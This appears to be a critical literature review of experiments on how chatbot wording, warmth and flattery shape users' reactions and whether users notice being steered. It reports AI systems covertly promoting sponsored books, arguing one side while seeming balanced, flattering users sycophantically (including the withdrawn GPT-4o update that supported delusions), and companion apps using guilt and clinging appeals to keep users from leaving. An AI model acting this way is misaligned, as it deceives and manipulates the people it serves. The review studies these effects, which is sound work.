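The smart-thermostat experiment in *Don't touch that dial* varied wording and reasons separately. Its 500 American participants imagined setting up a thermostat at home and stated the temperatures they liked on a cold winter day. They then read a phone notification that used "might", "has", "will" or "must" to tell them about a new setting. The new temperature was either in the middle of a participant's preferred range or two degrees below it. About half also read a short weather report.

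The table gives the average reactions to each word on five-point scales.

| Word | Negative thoughts | Anger | Freedom threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might | 2.51 | 1.37 | 2.21 |
| Has | 2.48 | 1.50 | 2.46 |
| Will | 2.55 | 1.64 | 2.63 |
| Must | 2.98 | 2.00 | 3.03 |

"Must" scored significantly higher than every other word on all three measures. The researchers report that the other three words did not differ, but for freedom threat this is hard to reconcile with their averages. With about 125 people per word, the gap of 0.42 between "might" and "will" is around four times its standard error. Freedom threat seems to have risen steadily as the wording left less room for choice, while negative thoughts rose only with "must".

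The wording had no detectable effect on how willing people were to accept the new temperature. The researchers nevertheless say that the results support their hypothesis that authoritative language arouses reactance and reduces acceptance, although the evidence supports only the part about reactance.

The weather report had a broader effect. It reduced participants' negative thoughts from 2.83 to 2.44 and their anger from 1.77 to 1.49. There was weaker evidence that it also reduced the perceived threat to their freedom. When the new temperature was below a participant's preferred range, the report raised willingness to accept it from 2.82 to 3.46 on a five-point scale. When the temperature was within the range, willingness was about 3.7 with or without the report.

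This was an odd reason, since the message gave only the temperature, humidity and wind speed outside and did not explain why the house should be colder. Participants may have concluded that 50°F was mild enough to need less heating. If so, they accepted the setting because they expected to be comfortable, and the thermostat's polite wording had little effect. Testing a version with an irrelevant fact, such as the time of sunset, would have shown whether any explanation had the same effect.

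The researchers suggest that the weather report increased acceptance by reducing reactance, but their results for "must" count against this. In their analysis, each extra point of anger was associated with roughly 0.8 points less acceptance. "Must" raised anger by about half a point compared with the other words, so if anger itself lowered acceptance, "must" should have lowered it by about 0.4 points, but it had no reliable effect. It seems more likely that people who disliked the colder setting were both angrier about it and less willing to accept it, and that the weather report made the setting seem less unpleasant.

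This suggests that the polite chatbot's softer wording explains much of the drop in freedom threat in the burger experiment, while its reasons may explain more of the change in people's plans. The comparison is loose, because a thermostat announcing a new setting differs from a chatbot objecting to someone's choice of dinner. All participants in the thermostat study saw the same picture of a humanoid character, so the study can't show whether a human-like appearance changed their reactions.

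### Emotional support

Respectful wording matters most when a chatbot is meant to get the user to do something. A user who is upset may care more about whether the chatbot seems to understand. *Unveiling the human touch* (Kim and Wang, 2025) tested this with mental health chatbots based on GPT-4. The chatbots offered either a lot of emotional support or little, and had either a human-like or a machine-like profile.

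Strong emotional support reduced reactance, particularly when the chatbot also had a human-like profile. Participants who felt less reactance disclosed more about themselves, and those who disclosed more were more likely to adopt healthy ways of coping with stress. But the experiment varied only the support and the profile, so the lower reactance did not necessarily cause the disclosure. People who talk easily about their feelings may also resent a chatbot less.

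The result with the human-like profile fits the politeness account better than social agency theory, which predicts that human-like cues increase reactance. This result may not apply to other kinds of chatbot, because people who discuss their stress usually want sympathy. Emotional support is also hard to classify. Telling a stressed user that their feelings make sense is both friendly and respectful of their point of view, but it becomes flattery if the chatbot says the same about every grievance.

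Disclosure may help people cope, as Kim and Wang found, but a less guarded user may also tell a company things they would rather have kept private. Whether the lower reactance benefited the user would depend partly on what happened to the information.

### Praise and emojis

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested a warm assistant on a task where people had little need for sympathy. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to approve or reject a budget for flood barriers in an invented city. Experts had recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants also rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4 and gave their decision and rating again.

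The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue that the experts exaggerated the risks, and gave it the same arguments for every participant. A warm version praised the participant's questions with phrases such as "Great question" and added emojis. A personalised version explained the arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Each participant used an assistant that was warm, personalised, both or neither.

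| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Approvers who switched to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not personalised | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, personalised | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, not personalised | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, personalised | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding praise, greetings and emojis made it about 7 points less persuasive, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 1 to 14 points). The effect also depended on the assistant not being personalised. Averaged across personalised and unpersonalised assistants, warmth lowered persuasion by only 1.9 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

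Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to a person's background suit a warm assistant but seem out of place from a neutral one. That might explain why warmth and personalisation together did better than either alone, but they did not test this. The pattern is unusual enough that it needs replication before anyone designs an assistant around it.

The researchers also offer two explanations for why warmth alone backfired. Praise may have made participants suspect that the assistant was trying to persuade them, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict. Alternatively, the emojis may have made it seem less competent, as earlier research found with smiling emoticons in formal settings. The experiment measured neither reactance nor suspicion, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. The warm answers were also easier to read, and the effect of warmth alone was no longer significant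 once the researchers adjusted for readability. Since the warm style itself changed readability, this adjustment may have removed part of the effect they wanted to measure.

Whatever the cause, it did not noticeably affect decisions. Between 54% and 60% of participants who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they used. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it. This imbalance suggests that the assistant had a strong influence, although there was no comparison group that decided twice without talking to it. Each of the assistant's answers also ended by encouraging participants to reconsider the budget, which may have led some to change their minds.

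Warmth could still affect decisions, even though the switching rates were similar. Each version had only about 70 people who had first approved the budget, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. People might also have been more careful if a bad choice could have led to real flooding.

Someone could still think the experts fairly competent and decide, after hearing the other side, that the city should spend the money elsewhere. This may explain why so many people changed their decision although average confidence fell by at most 11.5 points.

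The experiment also illustrates that people can notice an argument without knowing why they are hearing it. Participants could probably tell that the assistant was arguing that the budget was too high, but they did not know that the researchers had instructed it to argue for only one side, and nobody told them afterwards. Their decisions may have been reasonable given the arguments they heard, but the assistant gave them a misleading impression of how balanced its advice was.

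### Flattery in a spoken conversation

The warm assistant in the flood experiment praised participants' questions but still argued against the experts most participants had initially supported. Flattery can also make an argument sound like agreement. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) looked for this in spoken conversations with GPT-4o about feminism.

In one experiment, 616 participants in the United Kingdom gave their views on feminism on a scale from 0 (it had not gone far enough) to 10 (it had gone too far). Most then talked to a chatbot for about ten minutes. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough and another that it had gone too far, but did not tell either to persuade anyone. A third version had no assigned position. A control group recorded their own views without talking to the chatbot.

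The table shows how each version changed opinions compared with the control group, and how often the model was sycophantic.

| Position given to the model | Change in opinion (0–10) | Sycophantic conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 | 87% |
| Too far | +0.38 | 87% |
| None | −0.37 | 98% |

Both assigned positions moved opinions in the expected direction. The model with no assigned position also moved opinions towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough. Participants who began furthest from the "not far enough" position moved most towards it, which is the opposite of a boomerang effect, although they had the most room to move. Some participants may have given the answer they thought more socially acceptable.

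Frantzi and colleagues counted a conversation as sycophantic if the model reinforced the user's opinion and avoided any real challenge, including by softening its disagreement until little of it remained. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified the transcripts. The researchers had refined its instructions on 38 conversations that they classified by hand, then checked it on another 19. Its classifications matched theirs on 92% of judgements across all the features they coded.

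People who had sycophantic conversations felt better about those conversations, thought the model agreed with them more and found it more persuasive. But sycophancy was not associated with changes in their opinions. The estimated difference was −0.05 points on the 11-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.54 to 0.44. That interval includes effects as large as the shift produced by the model with no assigned position.

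The estimate is imprecise because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy. The researchers also observed sycophancy rather than assigning it. The model may have flattered people who were already friendly or who agreed with it, and they would probably have enjoyed the conversation anyway.

Another problem arises if the researchers used the same opinion score here as in their main analysis. If sycophancy made both versions of the model more persuasive, it would lower scores when the model argued "not far enough" and raise them when it argued "too far", and the two effects could cancel in the overall estimate. Measuring movement towards the model's position would avoid this. The finding therefore doesn't support the idea that flattery changes opinions, but it doesn't rule it out.

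Participants also misjudged the model's influence. They rated the three versions about equally persuasive, though one changed opinions more than twice as much as either of the others. The version that argued feminism had gone too far changed the subject in 55% of conversations, compared with 21% to 27% for the other versions. It addressed the stated reasons of only about a quarter of the people who disagreed with it. Frantzi and colleagues call this the model's "poker face", because it stayed agreeable even when its arguments were weak.

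### What each kind of warmth changes

Frantzi and colleagues' finding is a reason to be cautious about the persuasiveness ratings in the burger experiment. Participants rated the polite chatbot as more persuasive, but people who enjoy a conversation may overestimate how much it influenced them, and people annoyed by a command may refuse to admit that it made sense. Participants' stated plans were consistent with their ratings, but both came from the same questionnaire about an imaginary dinner.

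Wording that respects users' choice has the best evidence for reducing reactance. Suggestions felt less threatening to users' freedom than commands in the burger experiment, and "might" felt less threatening than "must" in the thermostat study, where both wordings were equally likely to come with a reason. The evidence that respectful wording changes what people do is much weaker. Respectful wording may therefore leave users feeling freer without making them more likely to take the assistant's advice.

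Friendliness has less consistent effects, probably because people want different things from different machines. Emotional support from a mental health chatbot reduced users' reactance, while emojis made a flood-risk adviser less persuasive. Cox and colleagues describe an exercise robot that people found friendly but sometimes insincere when it was polite. When it was rude, people felt more competitive and exercised harder. Cox and colleagues also cite research in which people resisted commands less if they had expected an assertive agent, so someone who chooses a strict fitness coach may be less likely to resist being told "you must do ten more".

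None of these experiments shows whether flattery increases or reduces reactance. In the flood experiment, the warm assistant used both praise and emojis, so either could have reduced its influence. In the spoken conversations, flattery was associated with better feelings about the model, but nobody asked participants whether they felt pressured. If flattery reduces reactance, the pleasure of being agreed with might discourage users from checking the argument. That possibility matters more than the small differences in opinion measured so far, but it needs a direct test.

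The assistants' arguments and explanations seem to have mattered more than any of these styles. The four versions of the flood-risk assistant used the same arguments and led similar shares of people to change their decision. The spoken model moved opinions in different directions depending on the position it took, and the weather report made people more willing to accept a colder house. Making an assistant less friendly or flattering may therefore not make it less influential.

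A friendly assistant that doesn't flatter may also be hard to build. Yazan and colleagues cite research showing that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A company that asks only for a friendlier tone could get an assistant that agrees with users more often, including when they are wrong.

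## Experiments on whether people notice being steered

Most of the chatbot experiments recorded what people felt or decided, but not whether they noticed the chatbot steering them. The book-choice experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* recorded both choices and noticing. In early 2026 Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose a book to receive after the study from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. (The researchers later found that they couldn't supply the e-books and paid out their price instead, but nobody knew this at the time.)

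A fifth of the books each person saw were sponsored. The researchers' software picked these at random, so they were on average no better or worse than the rest, and someone unaffected by promotion had about a 20% chance of choosing one.

### Five ways to promote a book

One group used an ordinary search page. The other four used a text chatbot that ran on one of five language models and showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored.

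| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Listed them first on each page of results | 22.4% |
| Chat with placement only | Showed them first, with the catalogue's own description | 26.8% |
| Chat with persuasion | The model had instructions to push them strongly and never say so | 61.2% |
| Chat with labelled persuasion | The model pushed them, but users saw a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
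| Chat with concealed persuasion | The model had instructions to push them without arousing suspicion | 40.7% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself. The 4.4-percentage-point gap between search and chat placement was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 13 points, so the chat format may have had a modest effect. The large increase came when the researchers instructed the model to persuade. All four chat versions used the same interface, and the researchers did not vary how warm or human-like the chatbot seemed, so the experiment can't show whether a friendlier chatbot would have sold more sponsored books or whether people would have been less likely to notice its steering.

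The models persuaded people partly by praising the sponsored book and partly by neglecting the others. In the persuasion version, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Caveats and warnings were 55 percentage points more common in descriptions of the other books, and perfunctory descriptions were 42 points more common. These two tactics predicted a sponsored choice better than any form of praise did. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so the link may not be causal, but it suggests one reason why people would miss the steering. Readers can question excessive praise, but they can't tell from a short, dull description that the chatbot could have made the book sound exciting.

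Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive. The researchers had told the model to keep its descriptions similar in length, and it also used fewer caveats and less personal flattery, such as "this is just your kind of book". It still led about 50% more people to choose a sponsored book than placement alone did.

The labelled and concealed versions ran in February, about two weeks after the other three, so participants were not randomly assigned between the two sets. The groups were probably similar because the researchers recruited everyone in the same way, but a small gap such as the 5.7 points between labelled and unlabelled persuasion deserves some extra caution.

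### From noticing bias to naming the book

After choosing, participants were asked whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw a list of every book they had been offered and ticked the ones the system had seemed to favour. Their score was the share of ticked books that were sponsored. Anyone who said no scored zero.

| Version | Noticed bias | Sponsored share of the books they named | Detection accuracy |
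|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement only | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat with labelled persuasion | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is roughly the product of the other two columns. For the persuasion version, 0.223 × 0.801 gives 17.9%. Some rows don't multiply out exactly because the researchers weighted the five language models equally. The 17.9% is an average score and not strictly a share of people, since someone who ticked one sponsored book and one ordinary book would count as half. It is low mainly because few people reported any bias. Those who did could usually say which book the chatbot was pushing.

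In the placement-only version, where the model didn't promote anything, 10.7% of users reported bias. If that figure is the baseline for general suspicion, only about 13% of users in the persuasion version actually noticed the persuasion. The corrected figure for the concealed version is about 4%, and the difference from placement alone could easily be due to chance.

The results also give a minimum estimate of how many people the chatbot swayed without their reporting it. Persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34 points over placement alone, so it changed the choices of at least 34 in every 100 people. Only 22 in 100 reported any bias, so even if the chatbot swayed all of them, it must also have swayed at least 12 who reported none. With the corrected figure of 13 in 100, that minimum rises to about 21.

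The concealed version swayed about 14 people in 100, and about 15 in 100 reported bias, so the uncorrected figures don't show whether anyone was swayed without noticing. Most of those 15 were probably suspicious for other reasons. If the correction is about right, at least 9 in 100 people changed their choice without noticing why.

### Noticing without minding

People may have noticed the promotion and not minded it. The results from the labelled version give this objection some support. Everyone in that group received a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw the word "Sponsored" beside them, yet 60% said they had noticed no bias. Some probably skipped the warning. Others may have regarded a labelled promotion as ordinary advertising and used the word "bias" only for something underhand. Friestad and Wright's shopper who gladly takes the discount might well say they had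 noticed no bias.

As a rough calculation, suppose that everyone in the labelled group knew about the promotion, and that knowing raised reports of bias by 29 points, from 10.7% to 39.9%. Unlabelled persuasion raised them by nearly 12 points, or 40% as much, which would suggest that 40% of users in that group had noticed the promotion. The chatbot may have swayed as few as 34% of them, so everyone it swayed could have known about the promotion.

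This estimate is almost certainly too high. Some people in the labelled group must have missed the warning, and someone who catches a chatbot secretly promoting books has more reason to call it biased than someone who was told openly. The true share of users who noticed the persuasion is probably well below 40%, but the wording of the question leaves a wide range of possible values. A better question would have been whether the chatbot was trying to get people to choose particular books, because a person can say yes to that without complaining.

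Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for the low figures. The session typically took about 11 minutes, and the survey came straight after the choice. People who reported bias in the persuasion version had little trouble identifying the right books. Still, the list of books appeared only after someone reported bias, so a user who had briefly wondered about one glowing description got no reminder of it. Asking during the conversation would catch such passing doubts, but it would also prompt doubts that users wouldn't otherwise have had.

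The labels also test whether the influence depended on going unnoticed. They roughly doubled detection accuracy but reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, which was not significant. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the labels may have had a larger effect, but more than half of the labelled group still chose a sponsored book. Those who read the label and chose the book anyway count as people who notice influence and accept it. The chatbot may have encouraged them, since the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

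Participants showed little sign of resistance before the researchers revealed the sponsorship. The survey did not measure freedom threat or anger. The researchers asked whether participants felt in control of the shopping process, but combined the answers with others in a general satisfaction score, which was about the same for the persuasive chatbot as for the one that only placed books first. Participants rated their overall experience with both chatbots at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for search.

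### Giving the book back

Before learning about the sponsorship, participants could keep their book or exchange it for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable differences between the five versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasive chatbot had genuinely convinced participants, because people who didn't really want the book would have exchanged it more often.

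The evidence is weaker than that. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet about two-thirds of participants gave theirs up for a dollar, so most can't have wanted it much. Sponsored books were also as good as the others on average, so a reader steered from one decent thriller to another lost very little. A shop that promoted its highest-margin products might have more items returned.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion versions, by 3.2 points with placement only, and by 1.2 points with search, a drop that was not significant. In the unlabelled persuasion version, about 152 people had originally kept their book. After the reveal, 26 of them, or roughly one in six, switched to the dollar, while 5 people switched from the dollar to the book.

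Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop as reactance to perceived manipulation, meaning that people gave up the book to restore their freedom. But the researchers reported no measure of anger after the disclosure, and there are at least two other explanations.

One possible explanation is that people had taken the chatbot's enthusiasm as a reason to think a novel would suit them, and then learned that the software had picked it at random. Someone who had valued the book at slightly more than a dollar could calmly decide that it was worth slightly less. Another possible explanation is regret, since a person who feels foolish for having believed the chatbot may not want a reminder of it on their Kindle.

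If people gave up their books because they had learned about the sponsorship, the labelled group, who had already been told, should have done so less often. But the share who kept their books fell by the same 5 points in that group, which is evidence against the information explanation unless many people had ignored the labels or learned much more from the full disclosure. The result fits reactance no better, because people who had been warned had less reason to feel deceived.

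The reactance explanation also fits the placement group poorly. That group's model had not tried to persuade anyone, and only 27% of its users had chosen a sponsored book, compared with 61% in the persuasion group. Yet its drop of 3.2 points was too close to the persuasion group's 5.2 to be distinguished in this experiment. If only people who had chosen sponsored books changed their minds, they did so at least as often when the chatbot had merely shown the book first. Some participants may also have thought that the researchers expected them to switch, since they had just heard about manipulation and were then asked the same question again.

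Regret or new information could explain the drop about as well as reactance. To tell these apart, researchers could measure anger after the disclosure and tell a random half of the participants, truthfully, that a neutral assistant had also recommended their book. This would restore much of the lost information without undoing the manipulation. People who still gave up the book would more likely be reacting against the steering itself.

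### Suggestions inside a sentence

A writing assistant that suggests how to finish the user's own sentence looks much less like an attempt to persuade than a shopping chatbot, which addresses the user as a separate adviser. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested a writing assistant built on GPT-3, now several generations old. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others saw suggested text in grey whenever they paused, and could accept it word by word with the tab key. The researchers had set up the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

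People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the view it favoured. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. People with an assistant composed 63% of their sentences without accepting any of its words, so they had not simply let it write for them.

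To find out whether people had noticed the slant, the researchers asked them whether the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% of those who already shared the assistant's view said they were not, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. The question combines two judgments, so someone who found the suggestions reasonable but one-sided might have said yes despite noticing the slant. The difference between the groups also suggests that people judge balance partly by whether they agree, which would make one-sided suggestions hardest to notice for people who already lean the same way.

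Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the writing task, because they feared people would then defend them. They could therefore compare groups but not measure how any one person's opinion changed. They also had no group that read the same arguments without co-writing. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) addressed both problems. It reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

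In one experiment, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some used an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. They ended up nearly half a point more in favour of it, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without help. Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing alone, and this had less effect. The arguments were therefore only part of the influence, and seeing them mid-sentence while writing seems to have added to it.

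About 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its words, but their opinions were also closer to its view. Seeing the suggestions may have been enough to influence them. But people chose whether to accept the suggestions, so those who refused them all may have differed from the control group from the start, and this experiment had no earlier measure of their opinions.

In the other experiment, the researchers asked participants for their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a biased assistant, this time based on GPT-4, shifted towards its position, while the control group's opinions did not change. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.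 Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

Some participants in this experiment learned about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the change in opinion. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The researchers had expected the warning to work. A general warning doesn't help a writer spot the slant in a particular sentence, so warnings that appear beside each suggestion might do better.

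Together with the result for "Sponsored" labels, this result suggests that the steering does not depend on people being unaware of it. It also counts against reactance as a natural defence, since reactance might have led people who had just heard that an assistant was biased to move away from its view. Williams-Ceci offers several possible reasons why opinions changed. People may infer their opinions from what they have written, adjust them to avoid inconsistency, or have the assistant's arguments fresh in their minds. None of these requires trust in the assistant, so knowing that it is biased might not weaken them much. The experiments measured opinions only shortly after writing, and the change may fade.

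### Flattery that sounds objective

A sycophantic assistant mostly confirms what people already think, so it gives them even less reason to suspect influence than a writing assistant that can move them away from their earlier opinions. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, over eight exchanges. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

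People who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers 9% better and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

Some participants wrote that the approving chatbot was "objective", "fair" or free from bias, and such remarks were about as common for the other version. Cheng and colleagues conclude that people can mistake uncritical approval for a neutral opinion, which defeats the purpose of asking for an outside view. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* adds that people who saw the approving chatbot as objective had a stronger wish to return to it.

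The comparison has a serious limitation because neither chatbot was objective. The researchers had told one to take the user's side and the other to oppose it, yet people called them fair at similar rates. They may have expected any chatbot to be neutral and described it that way whatever it said. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research supporting this explanation, in which people saw chatbots as less biased and less intent on persuading than human sources, and were less resistant when a chatbot contradicted them. Without a neutral version, it is also unclear how much of the one-point gap came from flattery, since criticism may have lowered people's opinion of their own conduct.

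Another experiment by the same researchers is the only one here that varied friendliness separately from what the assistant said. 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which most readers of an online forum had blamed them. They then read a reply that either sided with them or told them they were wrong, written in either a machine-like style or the style of a close friend. Whether the reply took their side mattered far more than its style, which did not affect how right people thought they were or whether they wanted to make amends. The friendly style had small effects on how they saw the chatbot, and seems to have increased moral trust mainly when the reply was critical.

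People can also notice a difference between chatbots without recognising it as flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, a 2025 study of novices solving technical problems, 24 participants used both a sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. The vast majority could not tell the two styles of response apart. Five people noticed slight differences but attributed them to features such as formatting, tone or the depth of the explanations. In interviews, many attributed the difference to their own prompting, saying they had known more about the topic or phrased their questions better. Users who credit their own prompting for a chatbot's agreement have no reason to discount it.

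Asking people directly produces a very different result. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had people rate chatbots on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Highly sycophantic chatbots scored 2.32 standard deviations higher than less sycophantic ones. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average score for a highly sycophantic chatbot would exceed about 99% of the scores for the others. The chatbots may have been unusually extreme, and the questions told people what to look for, but users can evidently recognise flattery when asked about it.

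These findings are compatible if people notice the agreement but don't regard it as a bias. A user who thinks they behaved well will see nothing suspicious in a chatbot that says so, and may rate it as both very agreeable and very fair. This would be another case in which people notice the chatbot's behaviour and don't mind it, but unlike people who accept a labelled advertisement, they would not have noticed the effect on their judgement. Researchers could test this by giving the sycophancy scale to people who have just discussed a real conflict and checking whether those who recognise the flattery are any less sure that they were right.

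## Influence in deployed assistants and what users report

Most people in the experiments described so far were doing a task set by researchers. Users of companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai, by contrast, choose to talk to an invented friend or partner, and some become attached to it. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports an earlier finding by the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. Most of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so their makers have a reason to keep users talking.

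### Goodbyes in companion apps

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when a user leaves. Users said goodbye in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other datasets, even though they could leave without doing so. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations. A goodbye is a clear signal to the app that the user is about to leave.

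The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, sending four messages and then a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply used an emotional appeal to keep the user from leaving.

| App | Replies with an emotional appeal |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
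| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The researchers excluded Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, from their headline figure of 37.4%. Including it lowers the average to 31.2%. About a third of the appeals suggested that the user was leaving too soon, a fifth implied that the companion would suffer, and 13% described stopping the user from leaving, sometimes by force. A friend might also say "You're leaving already?", so the mildest replies are not obviously manipulative.

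The audit provides good evidence of what real products produce, even for a new user. It can't show how real users respond, nor whether the companies designed these appeals or the models picked them up in training.

### Resenting an appeal and answering it

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five appeals taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. The table shows what they did on average after Jessie's reply.

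| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Hinted at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| "Grabbed" the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Demanded an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Said the user was leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Pleaded with the user not to go | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five appeals significantly increased all three measures. Curiosity helped explain why the hint worked so well, while guilt and enjoyment explained none of the increases. Anger partly explained why people sent more messages and wrote more words after each appeal, but not why they stayed longer. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that angry users sent a quick retort and left. One participant wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

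The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to an appeal. About 75% of these people repeated that they were leaving, 43% were polite, 31% were curious and 15% reacted negatively. The arm-grabbing reply drew negative reactions most often (33%), but 44% of the people who answered it were polite. Politeness, which Reeves and Nass also observed towards a desktop computer, may therefore have kept more people talking than anger did.

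In Brehm's terms, users can restore a threatened freedom by telling Jessie again that they are leaving. This also adds to the message count, so a company that tracked only messages could mistake resistance for success. The experiment shows that people can resent an appeal to stay and still answer it. It provides much less evidence that resentment makes them stay.

As in the vaccine study, the causal role of anger is uncertain, and participants rated their anger from memory. The appeals gave people something to answer while the neutral farewell closed the conversation, so an innocent question such as "What are you doing tonight?" might have kept them talking too. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Users who love their companion might feel much guiltier about leaving, and users in a hurry might not answer at all.

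In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It raised people's curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but did not change their enjoyment, so they seem to have stayed to find out what Jessie would say.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people each read one farewell exchange from an imaginary app. Their intention to stop using such an app averaged 74 on a 100-point scale after the arm-grabbing reply, 70 after the plea, 46 after a neutral reply and 43 after the hint. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that subtle appeals like the hint may prolong use "without detection". Yet readers rated all five appeals, including the hint, as more manipulative than the neutral reply. They seem to have noticed the hint and not minded it much, although the question about manipulation may have drawn their attention to it.

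Recognising the tactic may still offer some protection. In a webinar summary of this research, also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) adds that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to stay in the conversation out of curiosity.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had first tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

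Those reactions may have contributed to the problem. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

After the release, users widely reported that the model flattered them excessively, praised almost any idea uncritically and even supported delusions (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI says the model also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen from early monitoring, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

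OpenAI does not say how many users complained or what they noticed first. Regular users knew how ChatGPT had sounded a few days earlier, and they could compare examples in public. Fortune (2025) describes a hacker who posted what he said were the model's hidden instructions from before and after the withdrawal. If flattery increased slowly over a year, users would have no such contrast to notice.

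The trial users' approval and the later complaints are compatible. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand had objected, half a million people would have done so, even if everyone else had enjoyed the praise or noticed nothing. The episode shows that some users recognise flattery in a product they know well, but not how common this is.

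It is also unclear whether the complaints reflected reactance. OpenAI acknowledged that sycophantic conversations can be "uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress", but constant praise doesn't obviously threaten users' freedom. Users may instead have found praise for every idea worthless.

### Undisclosed persuasion on Reddit

People who post on Reddit's r/changemyview state an opinion, invite others to challenge it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from accounts that did not disclose the use of AI.

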